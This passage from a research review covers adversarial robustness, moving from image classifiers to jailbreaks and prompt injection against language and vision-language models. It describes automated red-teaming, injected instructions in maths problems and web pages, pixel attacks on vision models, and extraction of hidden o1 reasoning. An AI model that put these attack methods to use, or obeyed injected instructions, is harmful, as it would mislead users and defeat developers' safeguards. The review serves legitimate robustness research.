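
A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so d can't exceed that number. It is about 10 for real photographs of one class and about 3,060 for an ordinary network. The images that an ordinary network confidently classifies as "cat" therefore extend in almost every possible direction, and most of these images look like noise. For the most robust networks, d is still about 250. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 24 for photographs and at least 150 for the most robust networks. Volume typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which explains the paper's title.

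The researchers argue that this gap causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" set fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog has a "cat" image near it. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. Across 18 networks, including the Livermore one, the more robust ones tended to have sets with fewer dimensions. In the most robust networks, a few of the classes with the fewest dimensions yielded recognisable horses, dogs and deer from random noise.

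This account conflicts with Livermore's interpretation. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the problem to the networks and state that the perturbations that fool them do not fool people, although Fort had reported the opposite for his two images a year earlier. They ran no human study and do not discuss Livermore's, so they contradict its finding without testing it. Their work is more relevant to the 1,902 valid images, which the network misclassified but people could still recognize. There are more than two and a half times as many of these as invalid images, and even on the revised benchmark the network scores 17 points below the human estimate.

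The size of the measured gap depends on using photographs as a stand-in for human perception. People also recognise drawings and badly distorted pictures, so the set of images they would call "dog" must be larger than the set of dog photographs. Gaziv and colleagues even turned random noise into pictures in which people reported the intended animal 70% of the time, although the pictures of some animals were often unconvincing. A fairer comparison would directly measure the set of images people recognise, which is much harder.

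### Attacks that preserve the label

Bartoldson and colleagues propose two remedies. The simpler one is to have people identify invalid images and remove them from the benchmark, as was done for the 79.49% score. This works poorly as a general rule, because the 727 images are all failures of one network. Another network that classified some of them correctly would get no credit for it. Attacking that network would also produce new invalid images that nobody had screened, so each new model would need its own human study.

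The more ambitious remedy is an attack that produces only valid images. In the formula for adversarial training, the attacker would still look for the most harmful change δ, but only among changes that leave the labelled class visible to a person. The paper does not say how to enforce this condition. An attack tries far too many versions of each image for people to check, and an automatic check would need a model of human vision that the attacker could not also fool. The condition may also matter in training. When the team applied the weaker ten-step PGD attack used in training to a test image of a horse, the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. If the attack changes training images in the same way, the network has to learn to classify such images as horses.

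Later researchers have mostly checked validity after the attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, six people classified images covered with geometric masks and scored above 93% at every level of difficulty, so the masks had generally preserved the label. For *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), five hired annotators voted on whether each attacked image still showed the "same item" as the original. Their instructions allowed added or missing accessories, so the changes could far exceed 8/255. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) also aims to preserve the picture's subject and uses human judgments to evaluate the results.

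Such checks depend on the quality of the human data behind them. *SCOOTER* (2025), which proposes a standard protocol for judging attacks with no pixel bound, criticises earlier human experiments in that field for lacking statistically significant results. RobustBench has kept its old rule, so the invalid images still count as failures in the Livermore model's leaderboard score.

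## Language and vision-language models, 2024 to 2026

The Livermore group's later papers deal with language models and vision-language models, which also take images as input. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its safety rules. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page. The group has studied how to find attacks automatically and, more extensively, whether a model can resist attacks by reasoning longer before it answers.

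### Robustness without a pixel bound

Adversarial training works on images because the ℓ∞ bound defines exactly what an attacker may do, but the bound has no good equivalent for text. In the OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out that no one can list the possible attacks on a language model in advance. After developers train a model against the attacks they know, attackers find new ones.

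Gradients are also less useful for attacking text, because an attacker can change a pixel value slightly but has to swap one word for another. Attacks on text therefore rely more on trial and error. Failure is harder to define too. A classifier that labels a horse "dog" is wrong, but people may disagree about whether giving general information on plagiarism counts as helping with it. Vision-language models are still exposed to the older gradient-based attacks, because anyone who supplies their images can use PGD on the pixels.

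*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that without explicit safety training, larger language models are not consistently more robust. Larger models need fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, but more computation. In every model the researchers studied, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did, although the trends suggested that defenders of much larger models might eventually have the advantage.

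Making a model smaller can also affect its safety. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), including Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura, tested compressed language models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, one of which was adversarial robustness. Storing each weight in four bits largely preserved trustworthiness, but deleting half the weights clearly reduced it. In the group's 2021 work on image classifiers, some pruning methods had preserved robustness to fog and blur while deleting more than half the weights.

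### Training a model to find attacks

Automated red-teaming uses one model to find prompts that make another behave harmfully, so that developers can discover weaknesses before an attacker does. The prompts often lack variety. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the attacking model for each success, so once it finds a prompt that works, it tends to produce little else.

In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues used a training objective that favours variety, and spread the work over many processors. Livermore led the project, with co-authors from the Mila institute in Montreal and KAIST in South Korea. The method is a general one for training language models, and the team also tested it on school mathematics and summarising posts.

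The objective, trajectory balance, gives every possible prompt y a target weight:

R(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

Here r(y) is the prompt's reward, based on how harmful a classifier judges the victim's replies to be, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the attacking model would have written the prompt before this training. The training loss is

( log [ Z · π_θ(y) / R(y) ] )²

where π_θ(y) is the probability that the model writes the prompt now, and Z is the sum of the weights over all prompts, which the team estimates from each batch. The loss is zero when the model writes every prompt in proportion to its weight. Two equally natural prompts with the same reward should then appear equally often. The constant β controls how strongly reward counts. At the team's value of 0.05, a prompt whose reward is 0.1 higher should appear about seven times as often.

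Seanie Lee, a co-author, had already used this objective for red-teaming with other colleagues. The new part was making the training asynchronous. Many reinforcement-learning methods need fresh output from the current model, so training must wait while the model generates it. Trajectory balance can also learn from prompts written by an older version, so several "searcher" processors keep writing and scoring prompts with slightly outdated copies of the attacking model while one "trainer" processor learns from the stored prompts. Every ten training steps, the searchers add their new prompts to a shared buffer and receive the latest weights. The trainer draws about half its examples from the newest prompts and picks the rest with a preference for high reward.

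In the larger experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters attacked one with 8 billion. The smaller experiment used GPT-2, a much older model, on both sides. The baseline is the earlier method on a single processor, and variety is the average distance between prompts in a numerical representation of their meaning:

| Models | Method | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Successful prompts | Variety |
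|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Baseline | 1 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 100.0% | 0.32 |
| Llama | Asynchronous | 8 | 5.7 | 45.6 | 98.1% | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | Baseline | 1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 96.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | Asynchronous | 4 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 94.5% | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 | Asynchronous | 64 | 2.9 | 185.6 | 97.6% | 0.49 |

With Llama, the new method finished 6.6 times faster but used 22% more processor time. Keeping more old prompts in the buffer raised variety to 0.37 and lowered the success rate to 94.8%. With GPT-2 on four processors, the method also saved processor time, but its attacks were much less varied than the baseline's. Using 64 processors instead of four recovered only a little of the lost variety and took 27 times as much processor time. Bartoldson and colleagues blame part of the slowdown on inefficient communication with the buffer, a problem they believe a later version of the code largely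 fixes.

The method's clear advantage for red-teaming is therefore speed. The team did not train the victim models on the attack prompts, so the results don't show how much safer developers could make a model by using such a tool.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers can let them do so for longer, which increases inference compute (the computation used when a model answers). Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this extra compute protects against attacks. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, with no adversarial training for these tasks.

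In the simplest test, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct result plus one, or the correct result times seven. Some attacks filled the passage with many worked examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model made up to 25 attempts, learning from each failure. When the attacker's effort was held fixed, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions hidden in a web page also stopped working in most settings.

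Longer reasoning helped less against human attackers. Forty red-teamers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest reasoning level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. On harmful requests, the language-model attacker succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. It typically removed the harmful intent from the wording, and the researchers think that many of the resulting answers did not break OpenAI's rules.

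For images, the team used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. The attack was fairly weak because its designers had optimised it on other models, without access to the weights of the one under test. Zaremba and colleagues describe the result as an improvement because accuracy rose as the model reasoned for longer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack's success rate fell only from 46% to 39%. These rates count every wrong answer, including on pictures the model might have got wrong without an attack, but the model was much more accurate on the unaltered pictures.

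### The RICH hypothesis

*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, aims to explain why reasoning helped so much with text and so little with images. Four of its five authors work at Livermore. The fifth is Stanislav Fort, who ran the lecture experiment with attacked images.

Their explanation starts from the security specification, an instruction or trained rule to disregard the attacker's part of the input. In OpenAI's mathematics test, it was the instruction to ignore the marked passage. In the image test, it was only implicit, a tendency learned in training to keep small disturbances from affecting the answer. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to apply the specification, but the model can't apply it to an image it has misperceived from the start.

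The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) holds that extra inference compute protects a model more when the components of the attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model trained to follow instructions and, separately, trained on attacked images may be able to follow a security instruction about an attacked image, even if its training never combined the two. This ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalization. The hypothesis predicts that models that already resist attacks gain the most from extra inference compute.

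In a small demonstration, McDonald and colleagues asked three vision-language models to describe an attacked picture of an American coot, a black water bird. They then gave only the description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to name the subject. The least robust model described the picture as an abstract image of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck. Claude first named the wrong bird, but with more reasoning it named the right one. Across all the attacked pictures, more reasoning by Claude did not help when the descriptions came from the least robust model.

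The three models are all versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and differ in how much adversarial training they received:

| Model | Adversarial training | Average score under a 4/255 attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 1.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Brief retraining of the image encoder, up to 2/255 | 20.1 |
| Delta2LLaVA-v1.5 | Web-scale pretraining and instruction training, up to 8/255 | 61.5 |

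The image encoder turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. Bartoldson and Kailkhura helped develop Delta2LLaVA with Zeyu Wang and Cihang Xie.

### An instruction that helps only the robust model

The first experiment used a picture of baseball players with an insulting refusal written across it. The researchers asked each model to describe the picture while a PGD attack altered the pixels by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat the written text. Half the runs included a security specification telling the model to describe only the non-text parts of the picture.

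The measure is the attacker's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the attacker's text. Higher values mean more robustness. After 300 steps, the averages over two runs were:

| Model | Without the specification | With the specification |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2LLaVA-v1.5 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The same instruction strongly helped the most robust model, made almost no difference to the middle one and seemed to harm the weakest. The harm is uncertain because the two LLaVA runs without the specification differed widely. The gain for Delta2LLaVA is large and consistent. A rise of 8.7 makes the attacker's text at least 6,000 times less likely. Even without the specification, the probability of that text was below one in 200,000, so the model was already safe against this attack.

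The gain also depended on the researchers writing the start of each model's answer themselves. This text correctly described the players, so the model could obey the specification by stopping there. Without the prepared text, the specification added no robustness to any of the models. When the researchers used random words instead, Delta2LLaVA's loss rose only from 11.3 to 12.3. McDonald and colleagues take the random-word result as support for their hypothesis, because the specification helped only when the text already in the answer was consistent with it. That is a reasonable reading, but the specification failed as a practical defence against this attack, because no one who deploys a model can write a correct answer for it in advance.

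### Larger and smaller attacks

The next experiments varied the amount of inference compute and the size of the attack. The models had to name the shape, colour or texture of an object in four pictures, and the attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer. Since these models had no special training in reasoning, the researchers increased compute by lengthening the prompt. They told them to trust an accompanying sentence over the picture if the two conflicted, and repeated that sentence up to five times.

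Robustness here is the average number of PGD steps that the attacker needed, out of a maximum of 100:

| Model | Attack size | No specification | Sentence once | Sentence five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Delta2LLaVA-v1.5 | 16/255 | Not broken | Not broken | Not broken |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
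| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2LLaVA-v1.5 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The results fit the prediction. Against the larger attack, the five-fold specification made Delta2LLaVA about two and a half times as hard to break, while FARE-LLaVA gained 37% and LLaVA 19%. FARE-LLaVA gained more when the attack was smaller and the attacked images were closer to those it had trained on. Its averages at 16/255 have standard errors of about seven steps, but the gain was larger, from 17.8 steps to 31.3, when the experiment was repeated with twice as many runs.

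Most of the benefit came from adding the sentence once. In the repetition, FARE-LLaVA did no better with five copies than with one. The experiment therefore supports the value of a security specification more than the value of ever more compute. To check whether any extra text would have the same effect, the researchers tried random words on one picture. The random words had little effect on the two weaker models but raised the number of steps needed to attack Delta2LLaVA from 15.5 to 27.5, so part of its gain may not come from following instructions.

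The sentence itself is a more serious limitation, because in the colour test on a red football it stated that the ball was red. The model could therefore answer correctly from the prompt without using the picture, and a real user who already knew the answer would have no reason to ask. The experiment does show that a robust model keeps following an instruction while under attack, as the hypothesis requires, but it does not measure how well the model interprets images.

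An attack of 64/255 is also eight times the usual bound, and on Delta2LLaVA it visibly changed the picture. To make the model answer "cube", the attacker had to turn the ball into something box-shaped, and the box looked more convincing with the specification in place. As in the group's human study, some of the attacks counted as successes may be cases where the model correctly described the altered picture. Against LLaVA, the successful changes looked like noise.

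### Reasoning about attacked pictures

The researchers then returned to Attack-Bard and let the models reason in words. Each had to choose among 30 labels, either immediately or after describing the picture:

| Model | Clean, immediate | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, immediate | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
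| Delta2LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues report that reasoning significantly helped only the two robust models on attacked pictures, but this depends on their strict significance threshold of 0.01. LLaVA gained 6.5 points with a p-value of 0.042, which would pass the more common threshold of 0.05, and its gain differed from FARE-LLaVA's by six pictures out of 200. The pattern is clearer in the share of mistakes on attacked pictures that reasoning removed, which was about 10% for LLaVA, 22% for FARE-LLaVA and 29% for Delta2LLaVA.

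Delta2LLaVA scored 62.0% on both clean and attacked pictures when it answered immediately, so the attack, which was designed to fool ordinary models, had hardly any effect on it. Its eleven-point gain from reasoning is therefore the usual benefit of reasoning about a picture, which its adversarial training had preserved. This agrees with the hypothesis but does not show that reasoning can overcome a successful attack.

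Large model size did not make up for a lack of robustness. When the models chose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, reasoning raised Llama-3.2-Vision-90B's accuracy on attacked images only from 27.0% to 27.5%. It raised Qwen-2.5-VL-72B's accuracy from 13.0% to 18.0%, just short of the threshold. The same models scored between 57% and 69% on clean images.

The most direct test of the hypothesis used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open vision-language model trained to reason. The Livermore team retrained only its image encoder, using images with adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255, in 16,000 small steps on four processors. This comparison is cleaner than the one between the LLaVA versions, because Delta2LLaVA's pretraining differed from LLaVA's in more than robustness. With reasoning budgets of up to a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words), the retrained model gained much more accuracy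 on attacked images than the original, which gained little. In one example, a picture of a weevil, the retrained model's reasoning mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times and described it as absent, and the model answered incorrectly.

The main comparison used an early version of the retrained model, from step 9,000, and offered only the labels that occur in Attack-Bard. The team also ran tests with all 1,000 ImageNet labels and budgets of up to 64,000 reasoning tokens. In those tests, accuracy on attacked images stayed at roughly 15% or below for every version of the model. The original model's accuracy improved up to about 8,000 tokens and then mostly levelled off. The retrained versions' accuracy rose and fell unevenly, possibly because the retraining had damaged other abilities. Longer reasoning therefore did not lead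 to full robustness, just as larger training runs had not for CIFAR-10.

As is usual with adversarial training, accuracy on clean images fell, and with reasoning the two robust LLaVA versions scored about ten points lower than the original. McDonald and colleagues therefore recommend combining adversarial training with longer reasoning mainly for models in security applications.

### When attackers can read the reasoning

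All these results are based on a model's final answer. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens if an attacker can also see the reasoning. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including the STAR-1 models, whose safety training Bartoldson and Kailkhura had helped develop. They set the length of reasoning between 100 and 16,000 tokens by cutting it off or prompting the model to continue.

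The results resembled OpenAI's when the researchers judged the models by their final answers. QwQ-32B resisted about 35% of prompt injections with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Resistance to harmful requests barely changed. But when the researchers counted unsafe content in the reasoning as a failure, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. For R1-Qwen-14B, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%.

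A simple calculation explains the direction of the effect. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one such token in a chain of L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The decline is therefore partly a result of the measure itself, since a longer text has more chances for a failure. Wu and colleagues say that the decline matters little for most prompt injections, where the attacker wants to change the final output. It matters a great deal when the attacker wants dangerous instructions or a secret, because these are as useful in the reasoning as in the answer.

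Hiding the reasoning only partly helps. In a public contest, people extracted the hidden reasoning of both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use software tools while it reasons may also cause harm before it reaches an answer. When the researchers simulated such tools, one model's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

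This finding is compatible with RICH, because a model can reach better answers while revealing more in its reasoning. McDonald and colleagues reply that their gains need relatively little extra compute, and that lengthening the prompt instead of the reasoning avoids the problem entirely. The first point is fair for the short descriptions in the LLaVA tests. The second is weaker, because the longer prompts worked by supplying reliable information about the picture. Exposed reasoning is a minor risk when the task is to name a bird, but a much greater one in Bartoldson's example of an attacker seeking weapons information, because the reasoning may contain the answer even if the model then refuses.
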